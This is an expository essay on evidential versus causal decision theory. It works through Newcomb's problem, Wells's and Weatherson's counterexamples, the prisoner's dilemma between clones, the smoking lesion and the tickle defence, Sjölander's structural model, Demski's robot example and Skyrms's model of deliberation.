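Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong set of acts. Wells, who rejects EDT, agrees that the case fails and explains what is wrong with the average. Before the announcement, EDT recommends the Yankees. Afterwards, the agent should expect to do better with the Red Sox, because Red Sox bettors make more when they hear that they will win and lose less when they hear that they will lose. Their overall average is worse only because in nine games out of ten they hear that they will lose.

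Wells also finds that CDT doesn't always recommend the Yankees. Suppose the agent has heard that their bet will lose and is confident that they will bet on the Yankees. They must then be confident that the Yankees will lose, so CDT recommends the Red Sox. Arntzenius avoids this result by assuming that the agent has no beliefs about which bet they will make.

In 2019 Wells published a case meant to avoid both problems. It starts from a simpler game, in which a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so in this game the richer group has chosen better.

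Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it. If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that the agent will take it for free, the predictor turns the light on. If the box contains the invoice and the forecast is that the agent will pay, the predictor turns the light off. Otherwise the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light at no cost before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, and leaving out that $2,000 fee, the EDT values are:

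| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Light not seen | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

When the light is on, paying for the box is a sign that the predictor expected payment, and in that case the light could be on only if the box contained the cheque. When the light is off, taking the box for free is a sign that it contains the invoice. So paying is better news by $333 whether the light is on or off. But paying looks worse to someone who hasn't seen the light, because people who pay see it off three times in four, while people who take the box for free see it on three times in four. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and Arntzenius's case has the same form.

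A follower of EDT who foresees this will pay the $2,000 to avoid looking, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT will look at the light, take the box for free whatever it shows, and gain $1,000 on average. Both have the same chance of getting the cheque, because a coin toss alone determines what is in the box. Wells concludes that EDT is irrational.

A defender of EDT could argue that its followers do worse only because they can't make a binding plan. If they could commit in advance to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, they would, and they would do as well as followers of CDT. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't commit either and still do better, so the inability to commit can't explain the difference.

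In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also describes a case in which followers of CDT end up with less than followers of EDT despite having the same opportunities.

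According to Weatherson, part of Ahmed's reply is that Wells's game compares the two agents unfairly, because at the first stage they have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light. One expects to follow EDT later, and the other expects to follow CDT. Weatherson doubts that a defender of the original argument can use this reply, because the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different evidence. The follower of CDT expects the opaque box to be empty, and the follower of EDT expects it to be full.

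Weatherson offers a case of his own that avoids the objection. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who can't see the coin but has predicted the chooser's whole strategy, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
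| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible theory recommends Up after heads. After tails, EDT recommends Down, because a chooser who says Down can expect the demon to have predicted it and to guess tails, for a payoff of 44. Someone who always says Up reveals nothing about the coin, so the demon guesses at random and Up after tails yields an average of only 34. But saying Up after heads and Down after tails always reveals the coin to the demon, so a follower of EDT gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

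Causalists disagree about cases like the choice after tails, in which neither act dominates. On Gallow's version of CDT, the chooser compares what each act would gain over the other under each prediction. Up would pay 12 more than Down if the demon predicted Up, and 4 less if the demon predicted Down, so the chooser says Up. Since the demon guesses at random, the average payoff is then (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. Followers of Gallow's theory do about three times as well as followers of EDT, and their different beliefs about their future choices do not contribute to this gap.

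Weatherson doesn't present this as an argument against EDT. If the payoff were below 60 instead of 400, EDT would have the higher average, but neither theory's advice would change. The payoff is available only after heads, when both theories recommend the same thing, so it can't affect which of them is right about tails. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently appeal to average results.

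This is a better objection to the success argument than Wells's case because it doesn't depend on showing that EDT is irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein, who think EDT is irrational, claim that their counterexample also reveals a flaw in the success argument. Defenders of EDT who give up the success argument can still recommend one-boxing, but they have to rely on EDT's rule itself and on other cases.

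### Partners who think alike

Newcomb's problem requires an unusual predictor, but a similar conflict can arise between two ordinary people who tend to make the same decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects must each decide whether to confess, without knowing what the other will do. Schwarz's textbook gives these prison terms for one of them, who cares only about their own sentence:

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
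|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years | 0 years |
| Stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Confessing dominates silence, so CDT recommends it. If the suspect assigns probability q to the partner confessing, confessing saves an expected 1 + 2q years under CDT, which is between one and three. Suppose the suspect is 80% confident that the partner will make the same choice. Counting each year in prison as −1, confessing has an EDT value of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and staying silent has a value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, so EDT recommends silence. With these prison terms, it does so whenever the suspect's confidence in a match is above two thirds.

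The success argument applies here too, since suspects who stay silent serve shorter sentences on average than those who confess. The causalist can again reply that silent suspects tend to have silent partners, and that each silent suspect would have served less time by confessing.

EDT's case for silence is stronger when the two prisoners are more alike. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a suspect whose partner is her clone. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If the two are certain to act alike, the EDT value of silence is −1 and that of confessing is −5. Schwarz, a causalist, accepts that two rational clones will confess and serve five years each, though they would have served only one year each if they had been irrational. He compares this to blackmail, where blackmailers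 have little reason to target someone known to be irrational enough to refuse to pay whatever the consequences, but it doesn't follow that refusing is rational.

Joe Carlsmith thinks cases like this refute CDT. In his essay *Can you control the past?*, he considers deterministic twins, exact copies who behave deterministically and face identical situations, so whatever one does, the other does too. He grants that the implications are "extremely weird" and isn't sure which theory should replace CDT, but he is confident that CDT is wrong.

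The argument from dominance is harder to defend when the correlation is perfect. A twin who reasons that they would do better by confessing, whatever the other does, is comparing outcomes in which the twins act alike with outcomes in which they act differently, and both twins are certain that they won't act differently. The causalist replies that one twin's choice does nothing to bring about the other's, and that what would happen if only one confessed is relevant even though it won't happen. Carlsmith's example doesn't refute that reply, but it shows how much a causalist gives up by maintaining it, since both twins know that silence would be followed by a sentence four years shorter.

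The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion from the idea of rationality alone. As Fourny (2017) explains, Hofstadter's "superrational" players know that they are all rational and all reason in the same way. If reasoning leads to one answer, they will all reach it, so they need only compare the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means staying silent. But a causalist can agree that all rational players will act alike and still think they will all confess. Knowing that the players will reach the same answer doesn't establish what that answer is, unless each player may treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose.

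### How the prediction works

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem but doesn't always recommend taking both boxes. In his view, the agent should take both if the prediction relies on ordinary statistical patterns, but only one if it relies on an accurate simulation of the agent's thoughts.

EDT and CDT would disagree even if a statistical predictor did only slightly better than chance, and Neal thinks a well-funded and unscrupulous experimenter could reach that accuracy today. The experimenter would sort people by characteristics such as education, height and birthplace, and find out how often people in each category take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. The experimenter could correctly predict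 the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one.

To collect the data, the experimenter would first have to run a fake version of the game with a sample of people, perhaps bribing witnesses to vouch for earlier predictions. Later participants could then play a real version.

Neal also sets out the conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. The participant must have plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled and must care only about the money. The predictor must be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The most demanding condition is that nothing else the participant knows should change how likely the prediction is to be correct, given their choice. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only about her subject, and that nearly all philosophy students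 take two boxes, can work out before she decides that the opaque box is probably empty. Her choice then adds no evidence about what the box contains, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

The theories do conflict for participants who know less about the method. Neal hopes that a concrete description of the predictor will convince them to take both boxes. The description does make the problem resemble the hair-colour buttons, because the experimenter is plainly rewarding people for belonging to a category. But the participants still don't know how the experimenter has classified them, and their choice is evidence about that, so a follower of EDT could accept every detail of Neal's description and take one box.

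Some people do take only one box when they believe the predictor is good. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 40 people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas and then a small Newcomb problem. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or none. The experimenters told participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of people who took both. Of the participants, 65% took only the second box.

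The result is weak evidence about what people would do in a real Newcomb problem. The program didn't exist, the stakes were around a dollar, and participants probably spent little time on the decision. But Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers with about 70% accuracy. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, since they tested the rule on the same 40 people they used to find it. Even so, the rule suggests that a predictor could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

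Neal argues that a predictor could achieve near-perfect accuracy only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology. On a functionalist view of the mind, which holds that anything that works in the right way is conscious, the simulation would be conscious too. Participants then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. A simulated participant who takes one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real participant's box.

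Suppose participants think they are equally likely to be the real person or the predictor's simulation, and care about the real person's winnings either way. One-boxing then has a 50% chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain and a 50% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, so causal decision theory recommends it by a wide margin. If the predictor combines several less reliable simulations, Neal finds that it may be best to choose at random.

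Neal recognises that some people will think this breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem, since a simulated participant chooses before the predictor fills the box. The solution also doesn't work for every case of perfect correlation. Carlsmith denies that uncertainty about "who are you" can save CDT, and the prisoner's dilemma between clones shows the difficulty. Each clone cares only about her own sentence and can't affect the other's choice. CDT recommends confessing whichever clone she is, so not knowing which one she is doesn't change the recommendation.

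## The smoking lesion and the reply from felt desires

Philosophers are so divided over Newcomb's problem that critics of evidential decision theory (EDT) have looked for a more ordinary decision in which its advice seems plainly wrong. Their most common example is the smoking lesion, in which a genetic lesion causes lung cancer and also makes people likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who believes all this and would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

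The objection has four premises:

1. Smoking indicates the lesion, so it is evidence that the agent will get cancer.
2. Smoking does not cause cancer, and the agent knows this.
3. EDT counts the bad news against smoking anyway, so it forbids smoking to anyone who fears cancer enough.
4. It would be absurd to forbid a harmless pleasure for this reason.

According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, when it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers had much higher rates of cancer, tobacco companies promoted the hypothesis that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. If the objection describes EDT correctly, followers of EDT who believed it would have stopped anyway. Smoking does cause lung cancer, so the example concerns an agent with false beliefs, but a decision theory should give sensible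 advice to such agents too.

### Bad news without bad effects

Schwarz's textbook puts numbers on the case. The agent gains 1 unit of utility from smoking and loses 10 from cancer:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

Suppose that the agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. Under EDT, smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so the agent should abstain. (Schwarz's printed sum for abstaining has 0.2 where the second weight should be 0.8, but the slip doesn't affect the total because that term is zero.)

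Causal decision theory (CDT) uses a single credence in cancer, c, for both acts. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is. If the agent starts out equally confident of smoking and of abstaining, c is 0.5 and the CDT values are −4 and −5. The evidential components, −3 for smoking and +3 for abstaining, are more than enough to reverse the order.

With these utilities, EDT recommends abstaining whenever cancer is more than 10 percentage points likelier given smoking than given abstaining. In Schwarz's example the gap is 60 points. The calculation is the same whether smoking causes cancer or only indicates a gene that does. Schwarz finds this odd because, in the gene case, abstaining can suppress some evidence of the gene but can't make cancer any less likely. Someone who cares whether they get cancer, but not whether they know it, has no reason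 to make their life worse by suppressing the evidence.

Lewis's complaint about managing the news applies here too, but intuitions are much less divided. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's 2014 book, Schwarz reports that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice.

Some readers still hesitate, perhaps because they can't forget that real cigarettes are dangerous. *Smoking Lesion*, a page on the Alignment Forum, calls the usual presentation needlessly confusing, since a "lesion" sounds more like brain damage than a gene. It recommends a version about toxoplasmosis, an infection that supposedly makes people fond of cats. In that version, stroking a cat is a sign of infection but does no harm.

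*Egan and Agents* quotes a milder example from Huw Price, who later joined Ahmed in defending the success argument. In the example, doctors discover that a bodily state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate, and that this state, not the chocolate, causes the migraine. Price considers this good news for chocolate lovers who suffer from migraines, because they would gain nothing by giving up chocolate.

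In another version, a gene makes people prone to throat abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. Chewing gum gives everyone some protection against the abscesses, but people who chew die of them more often than people who don't, because most chewers have the gene. An agent who stopped chewing because of this correlation would be more likely to die.

### The tickle defence

A defender of EDT could insist that the agent should abstain, but most agree that the agent should smoke and deny that EDT forbids it. They use the tickle defence to reject the first premise of the objection.

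The defence starts from how the lesion makes people smoke, which is most plausibly by making them want to. People can usually tell whether they want a cigarette, and the desire, or "tickle", is already evidence about the lesion. They should become more confident that they have the lesion if they feel the desire, and less confident if they don't. In either case, whether they then smoke provides no further evidence, because the desire screens off the act from the lesion. EDT then recommends whichever act the agent would enjoy more.

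Ellery Eells developed the defence in 1982. He claimed that if agents monitor their own deliberation and know what they believe and desire, "evidential decision theory will deliver correct prescriptions" (quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*). Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, groups Eells with Jeffrey and the philosopher Paul Horwich. All three held that where CDT seems to give the right answer, ordinary conditional probabilities can give it too.

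Ahmed adopted the defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. As Schwarz explains, it assumes that the agent believes the lesion leads to smoking by causing a desire to smoke, and that the agent knows by introspection whether they have that desire. Ahmed goes through a series of supposedly realistic versions of Newcomb's problem and rejects all except some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither theory's advice is obviously wrong.

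Smoking can be strong evidence of cancer in a population and no evidence at all for the agent. Suppose, for example, that half of a group of 1,600 people have the lesion, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. The desire to smoke occurs in 87.5% of people with the lesion and 12.5% of people without it. With or without the lesion, 90% of people who feel the desire smoke, and 10% of people who don't feel it smoke.

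| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the desire | 720 | 630 (87.5%) | 80 | 70 (87.5%) |
| Don't feel the desire | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 720 | 90 (12.5%) |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 (80%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |

The bottom row reproduces Schwarz's 0.8 and 0.2. But among people who feel the desire, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate, and the same is true among people who don't feel it. The gap in the bottom row exists only because most smokers feel the desire and most non-smokers don't.

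An agent who has noticed the desire should therefore have a credence of 0.875 in cancer conditional on either act. Smoking has an EDT value of 0.875 × (−9) + 0.125 × 1 = −7.75, and abstaining has 0.875 × (−10) + 0.125 × 0 = −8.75. EDT recommends smoking, by the same margin of 1 as CDT. Both values are well below the −4.5 the agent could expect before noticing the desire. That drop comes from noticing the desire, and abstaining would not reverse it.

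Someone who doesn't feel the desire should have a credence of 0.125 in cancer. If smoking were still worth 1 to them, its EDT value would be −0.25, against −1.25 for abstaining. But a person with no wish to smoke would probably gain nothing from it, in which case they would have no reason to smoke under either theory.

The example also bears on the argument from better results. Across all 1,600 people, non-smokers have an average utility of −2 and smokers −7. Ahmed can hold that one-boxers' wealth shows they chose well without having to draw the same conclusion from the non-smokers' health, because he compares only people who have the same information when they choose. Among people who feel the desire, smokers do better than non-smokers by 1.

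### Influences that bypass the desire

The desire does not have to screen off the act completely for EDT to recommend smoking. With Schwarz's utilities, the remaining gap in credence only has to be below 10 percentage points. But a fairly modest influence that bypasses the desire can produce a larger gap.

Suppose that, among the 800 people who feel the desire, 92% of those with the lesion smoke, but only 76% of those without it do. Then 644 of the 720 smokers have the lesion (89%), as do 56 of the 80 non-smokers (70%). Smoking has an expected value of about −7.9 and abstaining −7, so EDT recommends abstaining even to an agent who knows their own desires.

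Bas van Fraassen suggested a case of this kind, in which the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers that the agent is then really choosing between trying to smoke and something like not smoking. Trying to smoke is not evidence of the gene, even if smoking is, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz thinks this is right.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses van Fraassen's similar version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner might slip and do the opposite of what they chose, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. Knowing their own beliefs and desires cannot screen off this correlation, because slips do not depend on those alone. Ahmed's answer seems to work here too. A prisoner can't choose to slip, and a decision to confess need not be evidence about who is prone to slipping.

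The reply from felt desires would not work if the lesion influenced the decision without affecting any desire, for instance by making people reason carelessly. The decision could then be evidence of the lesion even for an agent who knew all their own desires. But such a case is also a weaker objection to EDT, as Schwarz accepts for genes that bypass an agent's rational faculties. It is less obvious what a theory of rational choice should advise someone whose reasoning is itself a symptom of the lesion.

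Eells's original defence also assumed that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, as Eells and Sober explain in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. In a conjunctive fork, the effects provide no evidence about each other once one knows whether the cause is present. The 1,600 people satisfy this condition, because everyone with the lesion gets cancer whether or not they smoke. They would not satisfy it if the lesion had a mild and a severe form, and the severe form made both smoking and cancer more likely. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer even for someone who knew they had the lesion.

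Eells and Sober defend EDT without the assumption. In the example with two forms, a defence could still succeed if the severe form encourages smoking only by producing a stronger desire, because an agent who knows how strong their desire is would then learn nothing more from smoking.

Schwarz is more worried about whether agents know their own desires. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks whether introspection could bring EDT into line with CDT even in Newcomb's problem. In the ordinary smoking case, the agent only has to be able to tell that they want a cigarette.

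### Population figures and the agent's own credence

The first premise of the objection gets much of its plausibility from the fact that, across the population, smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. It doesn't follow that the agent's own credence in cancer should be higher conditional on smoking. Jeffrey's rule uses the agent's credences, which should take account of everything the agent already knows.

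An insurance company that knows only that an applicant smokes should put the risk of cancer at 80% and charge accordingly. The applicant, who knows that they want to smoke, should put the risk at 87.5% whether or not they smoke. Both can be right because they have different evidence.

Everyone belongs to many groups, such as adults, people who want a cigarette and people who have read about the lesion, and the rate of cancer may differ between them. The reference-class problem is the question of which group's rate should guide one's credence. A common answer is to use the narrowest group for which there are reliable figures. For an agent who feels the desire, that group is in the top row of the table. The bottom row also includes people who don't feel the desire, which is a relevant difference.

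Causalists suspect that this answer tacitly relies on causal knowledge. Vassend imagines an observational study of 1,000 people that finds more cancer among smokers. A follower of "naive" EDT would use the correlation uncritically and give up smoking. A follower of "sophisticated" EDT would first condition on a confounder, such as the gene or the desire, and the correlation would disappear. Defenders of EDT don't usually describe their method this way, but to a causalist they are emulating CDT by holding confounders fixed. Vassend's own argument against EDT is that this method fails in ordinary decisions where the best act will not influence the desired outcome.

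A medical example makes the disagreement clearer. Doctors tend to give a strong drug to their sickest patients, so patients who take the drug may die more often even if it helps them. Suppose that the records of 2,000 patients show these deaths:

| | Took the drug | Did not take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
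| All patients | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate among both the severely and the mildly ill, but the bottom row makes it look harmful. Some critics claim that a doctor following EDT would go by the bottom row and withhold the drug. But a doctor who can see that her patient is severely ill should compare 40% with 50%, and EDT then recommends the drug.

EDT also recommends prescribing the drug when a doctor can't tell how ill her patient is. The doctors in the records prescribed it more often to severely ill patients because they could see how ill their patients were. Her choice can't depend on the patient's condition in the same way, so it is no evidence of that condition. If she thinks the patient is equally likely to be severely or mildly ill, her credence that the patient will die is 22.5% with the drug and 30% without it.

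A critic can reply that she arrived at these figures by thinking about causes, since she had to consider why the other doctors prescribed the drug. Such thinking is even harder to avoid when a treatment has several stages. Suppose a lottery decides who gets a first dose, and doctors then check everyone's health and give a second dose mainly to patients who are doing badly. Comparing only patients with the same result at the check would hide any good the first dose did by improving that result. Ignoring the check would make the second dose look harmful, because the sickest patients get it.

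Statisticians can estimate the combined effect of the two doses only by making causal assumptions. A follower of EDT can make the decisions one at a time, using the result of the check when deciding on the second dose but not the first. They still need credences about how each patient would fare, and Jeffrey's rule does not supply them.

Jeffrey's rule also allows an agent to base credences on causal beliefs. Vassend argues that if both sides may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference between EDT and CDT vanishes. This goes too far, because Jeffrey's rule requires the agent to use their credences conditional on the act, however they arrived at them, and in Newcomb's problem these differ from the probabilities CDT uses.

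The criticism is a stronger objection to the claim that EDT lets people do without causation. If an agent has to think about causes to reach sensible credences, EDT removes causation only from the final step of the decision. Ahmed could answer that beliefs about causes are just convenient summaries of correlations, including those that randomised trials reveal. But that view of causation is disputed, and EDT does not establish it.

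### Sjölander's model of the case

In a June 2026 paper from the statistical literature on confounding, Sjölander also compares the theories formally. He complains that philosophers often claim one decision theory performs better than another without defining good performance. He represents the smoking lesion with structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on its causes. Smoking depends on the lesion and other factors, cancer depends on the lesion and perhaps on smoking, and utility depends on smoking and cancer. He represents an agent as one combination of all the background factors that the equations leave unexplained.

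Sjölander adds one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for the agent's subjective model of the world. He defines EDT and CDT by population averages, which their followers estimate using this model. EDT uses the average utility among people who do the act, and CDT uses the average utility if everyone were made to do it. He also proposes personal decision theory, under which agents choose the act that they expect would give them in particular the most utility.

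Sjölander measures a theory's performance by the average utility that people would get if a policymaker could make everyone follow it, for example through education. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. The proofs assume that people who follow a theory have correct models of the quantities it uses, and that their decision theory affects their utility only through what they do.

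The 1,600 people from the earlier example illustrate the first result. If they all followed CDT, they would all smoke and have an average utility of −4. If they all followed EDT as Sjölander defines it, they would all abstain and average −5. Half of them would get cancer in either case, so the abstainers would give up the pleasure of smoking without preventing any cancer.

Sjölander's theorem counts against what Vassend calls naive EDT. It doesn't refute the tickle defence, because the followers of EDT in it use the figures for the whole population. If they took account of their own desires, they would all smoke too, and average −4.

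The source of those figures also raises a difficulty. Sjölander observes that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, the lesion would have no effect on who smokes. If a policy made everyone follow EDT, nobody would smoke, so a model would have no average utility among smokers to describe. The 80% rate of cancer among smokers has to come from the population before the policy, when some people chose in other ways.

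Sjölander admits a "touch of circularity" in assuming the EDT model is correct, since the model helps determine the acts it describes. He replies that the model comes first and causes the act, and that reality may then match the model. This explains how the model could be right about the act everyone chooses, but not how it could be right about an act nobody chooses.

Personal decision theory outperforms CDT when the same act suits some people and not others. If 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off abstaining, followers of CDT might all smoke, while under personal decision theory only the 70% would. But Sjölander's proof assumes that each person's model predicts exactly what each act would bring them. In the smoking case, people would have to know in advance whether they were going to get cancer, and it is unsurprising that people who knew this would do best.

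Sjölander also remarks that it makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential utility for a single agent, because the agent's utility from an act is the same whether they choose it or an intervention imposes it. The two theories would give the same advice to an agent who had a correct model of their own case. The tickle defence requires much less knowledge for the theories to agree in the smoking case, since the agent only has to know whether they want to smoke.

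Sjölander's second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which decision theory people follow. Making everyone follow EDT could then lead the predictor to put the million in more boxes. Sjölander calculates that CDT has the higher average only if following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of £1,000 and £1,000,000, this limit is a tenth of a percentage point.

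Causalists can accept this result. Weirich notes that causalists already think someone who foresees Newcomb's problem may rationally make themselves a one-boxer before the prediction, even though causalists consider one-boxing itself irrational. But the result does show a difference between the two cases. A predictor may respond to how people make decisions, but a genetic lesion doesn't, so changing how people decide couldn't make anyone in the smoking example less likely to get cancer.

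## What an agent can know about its own choice

The tickle defence protects evidential decision theory (EDT) in the smoking case only if agents can tell what they want. In the example with 1,600 people, someone who couldn't tell whether they felt the desire to smoke could rely only on the figures for the whole group, so EDT would recommend abstaining.

Lewis made this objection in 1981. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought a decision theory should advise other people too. Something besides a person's beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not know how strong their desires are until they act.

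### Robots with hidden desires

Abram Demski gives a precise example of hidden desires in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), which tries to repair the smoking lesion as an objection to EDT. His agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs and the robot's utilities to calculate the value of each act. The first part can't access the utilities or observe the calculation, so the robot acts on its desires without knowing what they are, and can learn about them only from what it does.

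Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 units of utility from smoking. The others lose 1 unit, because cigarettes cost money. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not. The robots know this but can't see the list. Each robot acts at random on rare occasions, so the probability of smoking is never zero.

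Suppose all the robots follow EDT. If the smoke-lovers smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, so they would prefer to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence that the hunter was coming, so they would prefer to abstain. A commenter on the post calculated that if random behaviour makes the other robots smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers would settle on smoking about 1.5% of the time. About 60% of smokers would then be smoke-lovers, compared with about half of non-smokers. To a smoke-lover, smoking would be worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, and abstaining would be worth the same, 0.5 × (−100) = −50.

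Causal decision theory (CDT) gives smoking a value of 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40, so smoke-lovers who follow it always smoke. The hunter destroys the same robots in either case, so smoke-lovers who follow EDT nearly always give up a pleasure for nothing. Demski adds that choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help them.

This looks as absurd as abstaining in the original case, but Demski himself calls the robots "simply a bad agent design". A second commenter finds an inconsistency in their calculations. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other kind of robot, but still values that possibility as a smoke-lover would. The +10 in its sum is the value of being a smoke-lover that smokes and survives, which never happens.

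The commenter suggests that a robot unsure of its own utilities should consider each kind of robot it might be and use that kind's utilities for that case. Smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50. Both kinds of robot would make the same calculation and smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of anything. This removes the conflict with CDT, but it makes robots smoke even when they don't enjoy it.

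The same commenter changes the payoffs to argue against CDT. Suppose the robots don't mind destruction, and the hunter destroys every smoke-lover. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if it is then destroyed, but would lose 90 if it survived, because smoking would make it ill. The other robots would lose 100 by smoking, so they never smoke. A smoke-lover that follows CDT values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. One that follows EDT treats smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover, so it correctly expects to gain 10 and smokes.

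A third commenter defends CDT's advice with the example of a magic sword that rewards good people who use it and torments evil ones. People who can't tell which they are, and who believe that most people are evil, seem right to leave it alone. A good person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of using the sword, but the example rules out such introspection.

The robot cases show that EDT can give bad advice when an agent's beliefs leave out something its decisions depend on. They are weaker evidence against EDT as a theory for people, who usually have some idea of what they want.

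### Eells's argument for taking both boxes

Ellery Eells thought self-knowledge could answer the smoking lesion objection to EDT. He argued that a follower of EDT who knew their own beliefs and desires would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

His argument starts from the common cause of the prediction and the choice, such as the state of the agent's brain last night. Eells assumed that this cause can influence a rational agent's choice only by giving them beliefs and desires that make one act look best. An agent who knows those beliefs and desires therefore already has all the evidence about the prediction that the act could provide. Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle" because it concerns the agent's whole set of beliefs and desires rather than a single felt urge. For an agent with this knowledge, the million is equally likely given either act, so two-boxing is worth £1,000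 more under EDT, as it is under CDT.

Jeffrey argued that at the start of deliberation, the act is evidence about what is in the box. But people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end, and by then they know what those are.

Paul Horwich objected that agents might know their beliefs and desires without knowing how these produce a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind someone who doubts that they choose by maximising expected utility. Such an agent could still learn something about the prediction from their choice. Eells answered with a new version of the argument that describes deliberation as a process.

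In Newcomb's problem, an undecided follower of EDT will begin by leaning towards taking one box. Eells and Jeffrey had to explain how further reflection would lead the agent to take both boxes.

### Deliberation step by step

Brian Skyrms built a model of this process, which Huttegger sets out in detail. The agent starts with some credence that they will take both boxes. They calculate the EDT value of each act and become more confident that they will choose the one with the higher value. The new credence is evidence about the prediction, so they calculate again. Deliberation stops when recalculating no longer changes the credence.

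If the agent learns only about their acts, the conditional credences of 0.95 and 0.05 never change, and deliberation almost always ends in one-boxing. Skyrms represented Eells's idea by letting the gap between these credences shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. The EDT value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by the gap times £1,000,000, minus the £1,000 in the transparent box, so EDT favours one-boxing whenever the gap is above 0.1 percentage points.

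Skyrms's argument works for any gap that shrinks smoothly in this way. For illustration, let x be the credence in two-boxing and let the gap be 3.6 × x × (1 − x), which is 90 points when the agent is evenly undecided:

| Credence in two-boxing | Gap (percentage points) | Better act under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | One box, by £899,000 |
| 1% | 3.6 | One box, by £34,640 |
| 0.1% | 0.36 | One box, by about £2,600 |
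| 0.028% | 0.1 | Neither |
| 0.01% | 0.036 | Two boxes, by about £640 |

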